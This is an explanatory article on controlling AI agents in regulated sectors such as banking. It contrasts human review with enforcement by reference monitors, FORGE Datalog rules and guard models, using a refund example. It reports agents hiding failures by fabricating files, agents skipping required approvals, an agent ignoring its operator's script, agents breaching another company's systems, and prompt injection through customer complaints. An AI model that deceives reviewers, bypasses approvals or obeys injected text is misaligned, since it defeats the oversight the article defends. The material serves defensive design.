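# Human review or built-in enforcement: how to control AI agents in regulated sectors

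## AI agents and the two ways of controlling what they do

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan a series of steps and then carries them out through other software. For example, a chatbot can explain to a customer how to dispute a bank charge, while an agent inside the bank can open the customer's account, find the charge and refund it. Banks, hospitals, law firms and other licensed businesses have begun to give agents this kind of work, but they are still responsible for the results. They have two main ways of keeping an agent within the law. In human review, a person examines the agent's output or proposed action and may approve, change or reject it. In built-in enforcement, controls outside the model automatically allow or block an action, regardless of the model's output.

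Vendors use the word "agent" loosely. *The Mills Review*, a study of retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), notes that the label now covers older rules-based workflows with little autonomy (Mills, 2026). According to Mills, a genuine agent works out its own approach to a task, picks its own tools and judges when it needs a person's help.

### From text to action

A language model produces only text, so developers connect it to tools that let it act. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes tools as access to other applications through their programming interfaces. Where an old system has no such interface, the agent can operate its screens as an employee would. The model requests an action by producing a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and gives the details, such as a £400 refund to a particular account. Software around the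 model reads the message, runs the tool and returns the result, and the model produces its next step. The refund is not issued until the software runs the call, and many of the controls described below act between the model's request and that point.

A hypothetical bank uses an agent to handle complaints. A customer writes that the bank charged £400 in fees after agreeing to waive them. The agent reads the complaint, looks up the account, proposes a £400 refund and writes to the customer. Real banks are not far from doing this. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that NatWest was testing agents that investigate and analyse complaints, though that is still some way short of paying refunds.

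If the agent only drafted a recommendation, a member of staff would read it and decide whether to use it, and a bad draft that they spotted would waste a few minutes. Once the agent can issue the refund itself, a mistake takes effect before anyone has reviewed it. How much this matters depends on the step. Looking up the account doesn't change the bank's records, although it exposes private data to the agent. Issuing the refund changes a balance, and the bank may not get the money back.

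Letters to customers are hard to classify because they are text but become actions when the agent sends them. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which tests AI judges on the work of a simulated refund agent, gives the agent a reply tool whose wording has no effect on the world, "only on the customer". For a bank, that effect matters a great deal. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer demands a refund far above what the agent may offer, and a reply is wrong if it promises the money or claims that the finance department now has the request. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a refund agent that mentioned in its planning text the need to keep internal flags from the customer, then told the customer about internal notes on "past refund behavior". Neither message moves money, so a cap on refunds would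 not stop them.

### What changes in a regulated sector

A business in a regulated sector needs a licence to operate. It owes its clients duties beyond the contract, must keep records that let others reconstruct what it did, and answers to a supervisor that can fine it or take the licence away. A UK bank, for instance, owes retail customers the Consumer Duty, an FCA standard concerned with the outcomes customers get. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi explain in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the Senior Managers and Certification Regime also makes named individuals answerable for defined areas of the business, and requires them to be able to show that they took reasonable steps.

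If an online shop's agent refunds £400 to the wrong customer, the shop loses the money. A bank whose agent makes the same mistake may also have disclosed one customer's affairs to another, and may have to explain the decision to people who were not involved in it. Mills observes that a firm may need to show why it treated one customer differently from another, and that a useful answer is not enough if nobody can reconstruct its basis. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, would like the FCA to clarify what records firms must keep, how a customer reaches a human, and what happens in a dispute where no human took part.

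An agent's policy is the set of rules it must follow. Some of these rules are machine-readable, meaning that software can apply them without interpretation. For example, software can apply "no refund above £250 without a manager's approval" by comparing two numbers and checking for a signature, but "treat customers fairly" requires interpretation. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), a survey from IBM Research, excludes whole statutes from the policies that a machine can enforce because someone must first break them down into smaller requirements.

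### Where review and enforcement can sit

Suppose the bank adopts the £250 rule. It can have a member of staff approve both the refund and the letter before either goes out, which is what Mills means by "human-in-the-loop". This can prevent mistakes, but it takes staff time on every case and makes every customer wait. Alternatively, the agent can finish the work and staff can examine a sample of closed cases. A team that reads one case in twenty will come across roughly one in twenty of the agent's mistakes, and only after the customer has the letter. Sampling is good at exposing faults that repeat.

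The cheapest arrangement brings people in when an alarm goes off, for example because the agent has issued three times the usual number of refunds since morning. It misses problems in anything that isn't being measured. An alarm can lead to escalation, in which the system sends a case to a person for decision. OpenAI recommends escalation for high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*. Under all these arrangements, the protection depends on the catch rate, which is the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer detects.

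Enforcement can begin with access permissions. If the agent's login opens only the complainant's account, the agent cannot disclose a neighbour's balance. If it has no refund tool, it cannot pay anyone.

The bank can also place a check later in the process, at the tool call. Computer scientists use the term reference monitor for a component through which every protected action must pass. *LedgerAgent* (2026) gives an example from online retail. A customer returning goods asks for the refund on a Mastercard. The card is on the customer's profile, so it passes a general check of payment methods. A rule specific to refunds then checks the order's payment history, finds that the customer paid with a gift card, and blocks the call before it runs. The software returns the reason to the model, which relays it to the customer. The customer accepts a refund to the gift card, and the corrected call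 goes through.

The last place for a control is the payment system, where the bank can reject any refund above £250 that lacks a manager's authorisation, whether an agent or an employee requests it. That limit would block the £400 refund even if every earlier control had failed. But it would still let £200 go to the wrong customer, because the payment system holds no record of what the complaint was about. Such a block is a hard stop if the user cannot override it, unlike a warning that staff can dismiss. If the bank did owe the customer £400, the block is a false stop, which means that a control has delayed a legitimate payment.

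A bank can enforce human review with software that holds a refund until a manager approves it. The manager still makes the decision, and the software makes sure that nobody skips the review. But if the refund is sent to the manager only because of a sentence in the agent's instructions, the review also depends on the agent following that instruction.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

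The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to write it into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it responds. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. It takes almost no effort and can be used for any rule that someone can put into words, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the rule.

A model generates its output piece by piece, according to probabilities that all the preceding text shapes. The instruction "never refund more than £250 without approval" therefore makes a tool call for a £400 refund less likely but not impossible, and if the model produces the call anyway, the prompt cannot stop it from reaching the payment system. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes voluntary compliance, in which the agent may consult a check or skip it, from enforced compliance, in which no action runs without passing the check. A prompt is a weaker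 control than either because it contains no check.

The complaint is another risk, because it enters the same prompt as the rule. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. A customer could therefore add a line to the complaint saying that a manager has already approved £4,000, and the model might act on it, which is known as prompt injection. David C suspects that nobody will ever fully solve this problem, and advises designers to rely on fixed safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

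An agent can also mistake legitimate instructions for an attack. In a test that *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces, a support agent ignored its operator's script, which required it to offer alternatives before a refund, because it took the script for an injection attack. The same agent obeyed its $500 refund limit and escalated an $899 request. An operator would have had little way of knowing in advance which of the two instructions the agent would follow.

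Measurements support this, though the failure rates vary widely. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on episodes that risked a policy breach. The model made forbidden calls in over 98% of them without the policy in its prompt, and in 13 to 15% with it. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), rules in the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, and the rate ranged from 25% to 85% across models. Missing information was part of the problem in that study. A model cannot apply a rule against refunds to accounts under fraud investigation if it never receives the fraud flag. Both sets of figures describe risky cases, so they do not predict how many ordinary complaints an agent would mishandle. Still, a 13% failure rate is high for a rule that software could apply by comparing two numbers.

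A guard model is a second AI model that judges whether an agent's action complies. Adding one takes the decision away from the agent, but the guard can still be wrong. In *AgentPolicyForge*, three guards without special training let through 10% to 17% of violations, about as many as the agent did on its own. A guard trained for the task let through around 8%.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) defends putting rules in the model's reasoning. It argues that external rule engines comply well with the rules someone wrote but cannot extend them to unforeseen situations, whereas a model can reason from a rule's purpose. In one scenario, an agent recognised that contacting an unverified supplier carried the risk a rule existed to prevent, although the rule's stated conditions did not cover the case. One scenario is weak evidence for the broader claim that internal rules produce more robust compliance.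 It is a fair reason to keep good instructions in the prompt, and Baracaldo does not object to them as guidance, but it is a mistake to count them as the control.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and looked at how each one applies the rules that people write for it. Of 14 production policy layers, five rely on the model itself to follow the rules. These include the instruction file of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the rules files of the code editor Cursor and the planning instructions of the coding agent Devin. Other layers use rule engines that run without the model, or restrictions in the operating system. A single product can use both kinds of control. Claude Code, for example, also has a list of blocked commands that software applies directly.

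The count of five in 14 is not an estimate for banks, because the survey covers coding, computer-use and enterprise agents. It also relies on public documentation, and one researcher classified most of the material, with spot-checks by another. The pattern behind the count probably applies to banks better than the count does. Wang and colleagues found that who writes a rule largely determines how the system enforces it. End users write ordinary language, which goes into the prompt, while developers write configuration or code, which goes to a rule engine. In a bank, the people who know the complaints rules best tend to be compliance staff, who write prose. Unless someone turns that prose into permissions, checks and limits, the bank may have a thorough policy but rely on the model alone to apply it.

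Supporters of human review argue that a person should judge any action with serious consequences, because no set of rules covers every case and someone has to be accountable for the decision. Supporters of built-in enforcement argue that the system should make forbidden actions impossible rather than rely on reviewers, who get tired and miss things. Others would combine the two. They argue that software should enforce the limits it can check exactly, and that people should decide when a case requires judgement or an action can't be undone.

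## The case for human review

Defenders of human review hold that when an AI agent's action could seriously harm someone, a qualified person should judge it before it takes effect and answer for the decision. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, wants final decisions in sensitive areas such as health, law and tax to stay under human control, so that professionals keep their autonomy and remain accountable. It set out this position in *Interdependences between AI applications and liberal professions services*, an opinion it adopted in September 2025 by 98 votes to none.

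Financial regulators want the amount of review to depend on the risk. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international standard setter, published draft guidance on AI in June 2026 and a final version in October. The final version calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The practices are voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), so firms may adapt or ignore them. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, advises its examiners that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more direct human oversight. Under this approach, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model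 that only drafts internal documents.

### Why a person should decide

Many duties on licensed businesses depend on words such as "suitable" and "reasonable". A financial adviser must recommend investments that suit the client, and the same fund can suit one 60-year-old and be wrong for another, depending on their debts, health and plans. Defenders of human review argue that someone has to weigh these facts in each case. Bolling (2026), in *When the machine should stop and call a human*, makes a similar argument about relationships. Bolling, who runs an investor-relations technology firm, asks which customer needs a phone call instead of another automated email, and wants people involved in such decisions, "not just notified". But a language model can also weigh facts, so the need for judgement is a stronger argument against fixed rules than against letting the agent decide, and defenders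 need further reasons for choosing a person.

One reason for human review is that people can notice cases that rule-writers did not foresee. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do or every way it might fail. Thorough testing of multi-step behaviour also costs more than most firms can afford. They conclude that someone has to assess the agent's actions while it is working. Rule-writers have the same difficulty as testers, because they can only forbid mistakes they have thought of. Suppose a customer who complains about fees mentions that her husband died last month. A complaints officer can see that a cheerful standard letter would be wrong, even if the refund is correct and the bank has no rule about bereavement.

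The FSB's draft guidance recommended that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB dropped that advice from the final version and warned that agents "do not reason like humans", The Express Tribune reports. A manager who supervises an agent as if it were a junior colleague may therefore look for the wrong mistakes.

People affected by a decision also have an interest in reaching someone who can change it. The FSB's draft calls this contestability, and gives the example of a customer who appeals against a loan refusal because they suspect bias. The customer may know something missing from the bank's records, and software using the same records would probably refuse the loan again. Complaints staff without the authority to change the decision would be little better. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) describes a proposed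 right to human review in Malaysia that would require reviewers to have both the competence and the authority to overrule the system. However, an appeal comes after the decision and helps only customers who know they can make one.

One argument for human review is that professionals can be held accountable. A regulator can strike a doctor or lawyer off the register, which gives them a personal reason to check the work, and no equivalent sanction exists for software. Thomson Reuters, which sells an AI assistant to lawyers, argues that professional conduct rules already require lawyers to supervise any non-lawyer who assists them, whether human or AI. On that view, reviewing an AI tool's work is part of practising law, even if the tool rarely makes mistakes.

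This argument can be unfair to the reviewer. The Professional Standards Authority (2026), which oversees the regulators of health professions in the UK, warns against making frontline professionals solely responsible for risks that come from the wider system. It uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. If a hospital gives a nurse only 20 seconds to approve each of an agent's proposals, putting the nurse's registration at risk won't give them more time to check. Accountability also doesn't require someone to approve each action. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB think it more important to retain overall accountability. A senior manager can answer for a system without seeing individual cases, and separate legal rules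 determine who is liable.

Finally, a firm can learn from review what its agent gets wrong. In its draft, the FSB asks firms to record when people override the AI, look for patterns and use them to improve both the system and the review process. If staff keep correcting refunds on joint accounts, the bank has found a fault that it can fix. A block on refunds above £250 would not reveal that fault if the amounts were all small. These lessons depend on careful reviewing, however. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if a developer treats tired reviewers' approvals as evidence of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage scrutiny.

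### Forms of review

The strictest form of human review requires a person to approve each action. The FSB's draft suggests this where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving a health insurance claim. For agents that handle customers' money, the draft also suggests having two people approve transactions above a certain value. A second reviewer helps most when they examine the evidence themselves. If each reviewer would catch 80% of errors alone, and their misses were unrelated, 4% of errors would get past both, compared with nearly 20% if the second reviewer simply trusted the first one's signature.

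Reviewing only exceptions saves more time. Software handles the routine cases and escalates those that meet some condition, such as a low confidence score or signs that a customer is becoming frustrated. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes two ways to trigger a review. Designers can specify in advance which actions always need one, and the software that coordinates the agents can request one when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting costs. But a mistake may not trigger a review if it looks ordinary and has a high confidence score.

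Sampling can find some of those mistakes. By checking closed cases at random, staff can estimate how often the agent errs in the cases that nobody reviewed, which they can't do from exceptions alone. Because staff check the work only after it is finished, sampling suits actions that the firm can reverse. A firm might therefore use two-person approval for large payments, review exceptions among the small ones and sample the rest.

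Reviewers also need to see the right level of detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person may approve a plan, confirm a transaction or inspect the finished work, and sees different information in each case. Someone who approves the plan "refund the fees and apologise" cannot catch a wrong account number in the tool call that follows.

### Approving the £400 refund

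Suppose the customer who says the bank charged £400 in fees after agreeing to waive them is also the widow who mentioned her husband's death. The bank requires a manager to approve both the refund and the letter. The agent first reads the complaint and looks up the account. Nobody needs to approve these steps individually, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) accepts that a read-only step may need no interruption.

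The agent then produces a tool call for a £400 refund and drafts a letter. Software holds both. The manager opens the case and sees the customer's message, the note of the phone call in which a colleague promised the waiver, the list of fees and the exact payment the agent proposes. According to the note, the colleague agreed to waive "the overdraft fees". Only £340 of the £400 is for overdraft fees, and the other £60 is a charge for a returned payment.

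A strict reading of the promise would support a refund of £340. But the note also shows that the customer asked about "all these charges" and that the colleague did not correct her. The manager decides that she could reasonably have understood the promise to cover everything, and approves the full £400. The manager also rewrites the letter to acknowledge her bereavement and records the reasons for both decisions. If the customer or the ombudsman later asks why the bank paid, the bank can give the manager's own reasons.

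The software now runs the payment the manager approved. If the agent changes the amount or the account after approval, the software has to hold the payment again, because the manager has not seen the changed payment. The review might take eight minutes. The manager approved the same sum the agent proposed, but the bank gained a better letter, a recorded reason and the chance to stop the payment if the agent had been wrong.

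### What review needs in order to count

Defenders of human review often criticize poor review harshly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, argues that reviewers control very little unless they have usable evidence, enough time to study it, the power to intervene and a practical way to change the result. Without these, approval becomes "largely formal". The FSB's draft adds incentive to this list, because staff with the power to refuse may still have good reasons not to use it.

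*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software development, makes such conditions measurable. A competent reviewer can do the task without the machine and must practise doing so on a schedule. The time available for review must exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. If it doesn't, the paper advises firms to take the action out of the approval queue and let the system act within preset limits. Reviewers must also be able to halt the system quickly enough to matter, and the firm should rehearse halting it.

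Competence may be the hardest condition to maintain. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee agents lose the skills they need to judge the work, because they stop doing it themselves. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. This is awkward for defenders of review, because a bank that adopts agents to save labour would still have to pay staff to handle some complaints by hand.

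A reviewer's power to refuse depends partly on how the firm treats refusals. If a bank rewards managers for clearing 80 cases a day, each refusal slows them down and may lose them a bonus. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want firms to remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and to bar anyone who benefits from the output from approving it. In a hypothetical example from Deloitte, a bank's loan analysts override an agent less and less over eighteen months. The agent's accuracy figures stay steady, so no alert goes off, and the bank discovers only later that the analysts have stopped using their own judgement on borderline cases.

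A falling override rate could also mean that the agent has improved. To find out which explanation is right, a firm can plant known errors among the real cases and count how many its reviewers catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends such tests and suggests comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what they catch when they have enough time. A large gap would show that workload is causing some of the misses.

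### Who chooses the evidence

In the refund example, the manager read the note of the phone call. If the agent had supplied only its own summary, "colleague agreed to waive £400 in fees", the manager would have had no reason to doubt the figure or to notice the £60 charge. Defenders of human review therefore argue that an agent must not choose what its reviewer sees. Mitchell and colleagues write that a human in the loop helps only if the human can "independently see into the loop".

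In some research, agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files or substituting sources they had not been asked to use. An agent's summary can also mislead without any attempt to deceive. For example, the misunderstanding that led an agent to issue a wrong refund can also lead it to give a convincing explanation for the refund. Prompt injection makes this worse, because an agent that has accepted a false claim from a complaint may repeat it in its summary.

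The remedy is to have ordinary software fetch the original records and the log of the agent's tool calls, and show them beside the proposal. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already read. In the bank, the manager would decide what the customer was owed before seeing the figure of £400. This takes longer than reading a summary, and a reviewer with complete logs can have far too much to read. Someone still has to select the records that matter for each type of case, and defenders of human review want the firm to do this in advance.

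### Speed and volume

The most serious objection is that people cannot keep up. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that effective oversight is difficult when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, especially when they interact with other agents. Emergency stops and rollbacks may also fail, since some actions are irreversible. Even where oversight is possible, it can be expensive and can remove the main benefit of an agent, its ability to work on its own. Bolling describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 instances of an OpenAI system exchanged more than 70,000 messages, too many for any reviewer to read as they were sent, and broke into the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The breach lasted three days before OpenAI's security team realised that its own agents were responsible.

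Defenders reply that a firm should limit the volume. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes capping how much each reviewer handles in a given period. When the queue exceeds the cap, the firm pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers. Suppose a complaint takes six minutes to review properly and ten managers each spend six hours a day on reviews. Together they can handle 600 cases a day. If the agent can produce 3,000 refund proposals a day, the bank must either employ 50 managers or hold the agent to a fifth of its capacity.

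That reply works for complaints, because most customers can wait a day for a refund, but it works badly for card payments, which a bank must accept or refuse while the customer waits at the till. Proponents of human review don't apply it to every action either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and keeps human review for those that are high-impact, irreversible, unfamiliar or uncertain.

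Another way to limit the volume is to review something that changes less often. The FSB's draft describes a large international bank whose systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An agent looks for new patterns and proposes detection rules, and the bank's fraud analysts approve every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. With its help, the bank lost over a fifth less to fraud in the first half of its 2026 financial year than a year earlier, though these figures don't isolate the effect of the analysts' review. Reviewing rules lets people decide at a pace they can manage, but each approval matters more, because a bad rule could block thousands of legitimate payments before anyone corrects it.

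## The case for built-in enforcement

Supporters of built-in enforcement want a firm to decide in advance what an agent may do and have software block everything else. People would still write the rules and review the results, but a bank would no longer depend on someone noticing each bad payment.

Many people who hold this view work in computer security, and several sell security products. Markus Nispel of the networking company Extreme Networks argues, in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, that approval becomes a ritual as a system proves reliable and alerts multiply. He would give each agent limited permissions that expire and that the firm can revoke, and would have people evaluate outcomes instead of every action. In *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, Wysopal, a co-founder of the software security firm Veracode, wants controls outside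 the model to establish authority at the point where an action occurs. He puts very little trust in a model's own explanation of what it did. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* also proposes that people audit the guardrails rather than individual transactions.

One argument for built-in enforcement is speed. *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026) reports that Francis deSousa, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, told a conference that a human in the loop is "just too slow" for much of the defence against attacks by AI agents. Seconds matter in cyber defence, but for a complaints department, coverage is probably a better argument. A limit in the payment system applies to every refund the agent proposes, including those that managers have no time to review.

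Some mistakes are also hard for a reviewer to see. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, as an airline's customer-service agent on simulated tasks from tau2-bench. In 78% of its failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. The cancellation tool accepted any well-formed request, even when the airline's policy did not allow the booking to be cancelled. The agent could then report success, and a reviewer who read only that report would have had no reason to object.

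### The reference monitor

The idea is half a century older than AI agents. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Many of them could write their own programs, and a hostile user might write one that read files above their clearance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out a panel's answer, the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. Anderson draws the list as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. In a bank, the complaints agent's row might hold "read" under the complainant's account and nothing under payroll.

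Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. By Anderson's account, a Honeywell system of the time met none of them. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as part of the mechanism would not have helped, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Teams that tried to break in had also succeeded repeatedly.

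The comparison with AI agents matters most for the size of the enforcing component. Anderson put little faith in hiring people to attack a system, because if they failed, its security would still be unknown. A bank that tries 10,000 complaints on its agent and sees no improper refund is in much the same position, because it has learned only that improper refunds are rare on those complaints. Nobody can inspect a language model and establish what it will do with the next complaint, whereas a programmer can fully examine code that compares two numbers. Supporters of enforcement therefore treat the model as Anderson treated the hostile user's program. They assume it may attempt anything, and they trust a small component between the model and the payment system.

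### How FORGE reaches a decision

Enforcing a limit on a single refund requires knowing only its amount. Other rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, a rule may require an agent to read an order before changing it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that can apply both kinds of rule.

FORGE first records events such as messages, tool calls and tool results, and notes which earlier events may have influenced each new one. If the agent reads a complaint and opens an account before it proposes a refund, FORGE links the refund to both. It does this even if the model ignored the complaint. Palumbo and colleagues accept the unnecessary blocks this can cause because a missing link could hide a violation.

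When the agent requests an action, FORGE holds it until the record is up to date, then turns the relevant parts of the record into short statements of fact, such as that action 17 is a £400 refund to a certain account, or that action 17 depends on a certain complaint. FORGE also checks the credentials of whoever the agent is acting for, so the agent cannot gain a manager's powers by claiming to have them.

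FORGE then tests the facts against rules in Datalog, a logic language from database research. Each rule gives a conclusion and the conditions for it, and one rule can build on another. For example, two short rules can establish that everything that depends on a private file, directly or indirectly, is also private. Datalog always finishes on a finite set of facts, and the same facts and rules always give the same answer. Anything it cannot derive counts as false, so a missing approval is treated as no approval.

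FORGE blocks an action if any rule denies it, even if another rule permits it. If at least one rule permits the action and none denies it, the action runs. If no rule applies, FORGE uses a default that the firm has chosen. Allowing by default lets through harmful actions that the firm did not foresee, while denying by default also blocks legitimate ones. Other designs involve a person at this point. The rule engine in *Agentao* (2026) can allow, ask or deny, and in *Trident* (2026) a call that no rule covers goes to the user.

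### One rule and two attempts at a refund

In simplified Datalog, the bank's £250 limit might look like this:

```
Deny(a) :-
    Refund(a, account, amount),
    amount > 250,
    not ManagerApproved(account, amount).
```

The symbol after "Deny(a)" means "if", and the commas mean "and". The rule denies an action if it is a refund, the amount is above £250, and no manager has approved that amount for that account. Another rule would define "ManagerApproved" so that the only thing that counts is a record from the bank's approval system with the manager's verified identity attached. Suppose the bank also has a rule that permits the agent to refund fees to the complainant's own account.

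The agent handling the widow's complaint proposes a refund of £400. The second rule permits it because the account is hers. The first rule denies it because £400 is above the limit and the approval system has no record of an approval. The denial overrides the permission, so the payment does not go through. FORGE returns the reason to the agent, which sends the case to a manager.

The manager reads the evidence and approves £400 for that account, and FORGE records the approval as a new event. When the agent proposes the same refund again, the last condition of the denial rule is no longer met, so only the permission applies and the bank pays. If the agent had asked for £410, FORGE would have blocked the refund, because the approval was for £400. A claim in the customer's email that a manager had already agreed would make no difference, even if it misled the model, because the rule depends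 only on data from the approval system.

The rule also has gaps. For example, it would allow two refunds of £200 on the same complaint. A bank could prevent this by having the rule total the refunds, if someone thought to include that. Palumbo and colleagues did something similar in a test with a coding agent, where FORGE totalled the changes that no security scan had covered and blocked further edits once the total passed 1,000 lines. As written, the rule would also let the agent pay the approved £400 twice. *Trident* closes a gap of this kind by making each payment permission valid only once.

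### What each method can guarantee

A bank that only wants the £250 limit does not need FORGE. *Progent* (2025) sets permissions and limits for each tool. *Think Before You Act* describes AgentSpec, which expresses rules as triggers, conditions and actions to enforce. Amazon's Cedar language decides who may use what based on identity, group membership and the properties of the resource, and its makers have formally verified how it evaluates rules. All three systems always return the same result for the same facts, so they can guarantee that a call that breaks a written rule will not run.

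Agent-control systems differ in how much they can take into account. Palumbo and colleagues compare seven of them and credit only FORGE with tracking what influenced an action across several agents. They were rating their own work, but the distinction is real. Whether an email to an outside address is acceptable may depend on a file that another agent opened ten steps earlier, which a check on the address alone would miss.

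Fixed rules lose some of their value when a model contributes to the decision. In *Progent*, a language model can write the permissions from the user's request and update them as the work proceeds. Software then applies the permissions exactly, but the model may have chosen the wrong ones. In *ActGov* (2026), the model only extracts facts, such as where a detail in the call came from, and fixed rules determine the decision. A wrong fact can still lead to a wrong decision, but the model can no longer bypass the rules with a persuasive argument.

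Information-flow control labels data. A file marked "private" passes its label to every copy and extract, and the monitor blocks anything with that label from being sent to an outsider. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to coding agents. Its system runs each command in an isolated copy of the computer, tracks which files and network addresses the command touches, and makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows them. The paper also uses a proof checker to show that the system's 24 rules preserve seven properties over action sequences of any length, including that secret data never reaches the agent. Testing could not establish this, and the proof comes close to the complete analysis that Anderson wanted. However, the proof covers only the rules. Tests are still needed to check that the system identifies each command's effects correctly, and early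 versions let some attacks through.

A guard model can apply rules that nobody has managed to write exactly, such as a ban on misleading letters, but it offers no guarantee about any single action. Sistla and colleagues ran their monitor and Auto Mode, the guard model in Claude Code, on the same recorded runs. The monitor blocked all 344 harmful runs. The guard caught 91.6% of them with its standard instructions and 89.2% when it also had the policy, a miss rate similar to that of the guards in *AgentPolicyForge*. It sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run. But the monitor also blocked more of the harmless runs, 4.7% compared with 3.5% for the guard with the policy.

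The perfect score should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers refined their rules on runs from the benchmarks and counted only runs in which the monitor could trace every action. Monitors of this kind also cannot understand content, which the researchers estimate is necessary in 28.2% of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other, for example to recognise harmful code in a file that the agent was allowed to edit.

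| Method | What it can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on the proposed call | A call that breaks a written rule does not run | Harm that depends on earlier steps, or on facts the software lacks |
| Fixed rules on the call and its history | The same, including rules about what came before | Gaps in the rules or in the record of events |
| Information-flow control | Labelled data does not leave by a monitored channel | Wrong labels, and harmful content in a permitted message |
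| Guard model | Nothing for a single action, only an average error rate | Any individual judgement |

### Does enforcement get in the way of the work?

Palumbo and colleagues tested whether a monitor that blocks actions makes an agent less useful. They ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from tau2-bench. Each model attempted every task four times with FORGE and four times without it. Every prompt included the written policy, so the test measured the effect of adding enforcement to instructions.

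The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. GPT-5.2 gained most, rising from 63.0% to 77.5% in the airline tasks. Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0% in the airline tasks and by 0.2 points in retail. Chance probably explains the decline, because Gemini's losses came on tasks where FORGE had blocked nothing, and its results improved on tasks where FORGE had intervened.

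Blocking can raise success because the benchmark score depends mostly on the final state of the database. A forbidden cancellation makes the task fail if it goes through, but if FORGE blocks it, the agent gets the reason and can try something else. FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of the 600 airline attempts, and the agents still completed 52 of those. Reddy and colleagues saw the same effect with four simple checks, which raised GPT-4o mini's success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

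Reddy and colleagues also offer a likely reason for the small gain in retail. The benchmark's retail tools already block many forbidden requests, and when they added checks to a few retail tasks, the results did not improve. A bank whose payment system already enforces a refund limit should therefore expect little benefit from enforcing the same limit again alongside the agent.

Enforcement barely reduced violations of a rule that nobody had encoded. Both service policies allow the agent only one tool call at a time, but Palumbo and colleagues left this limit out of their Datalog rules. In the airline tasks, 34.5% of the turns with tool calls broke the limit without FORGE, and 34.0% did with FORGE.

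Palumbo and colleagues also tried FORGE on MALADE, a system of five agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes. An agent had to register for approval before it consulted the drug labels held by the US Food and Drug Administration. In 15 runs without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised accesses. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were correct with and without it. FORGE blocked 40 attempts to skip the approval step, after which the agents went back and registered. These extra steps lengthened the average run from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. The labels are public documents and the runs covered only three questions, so the test is stronger evidence that agents can recover from a block than that FORGE can protect patients' records.

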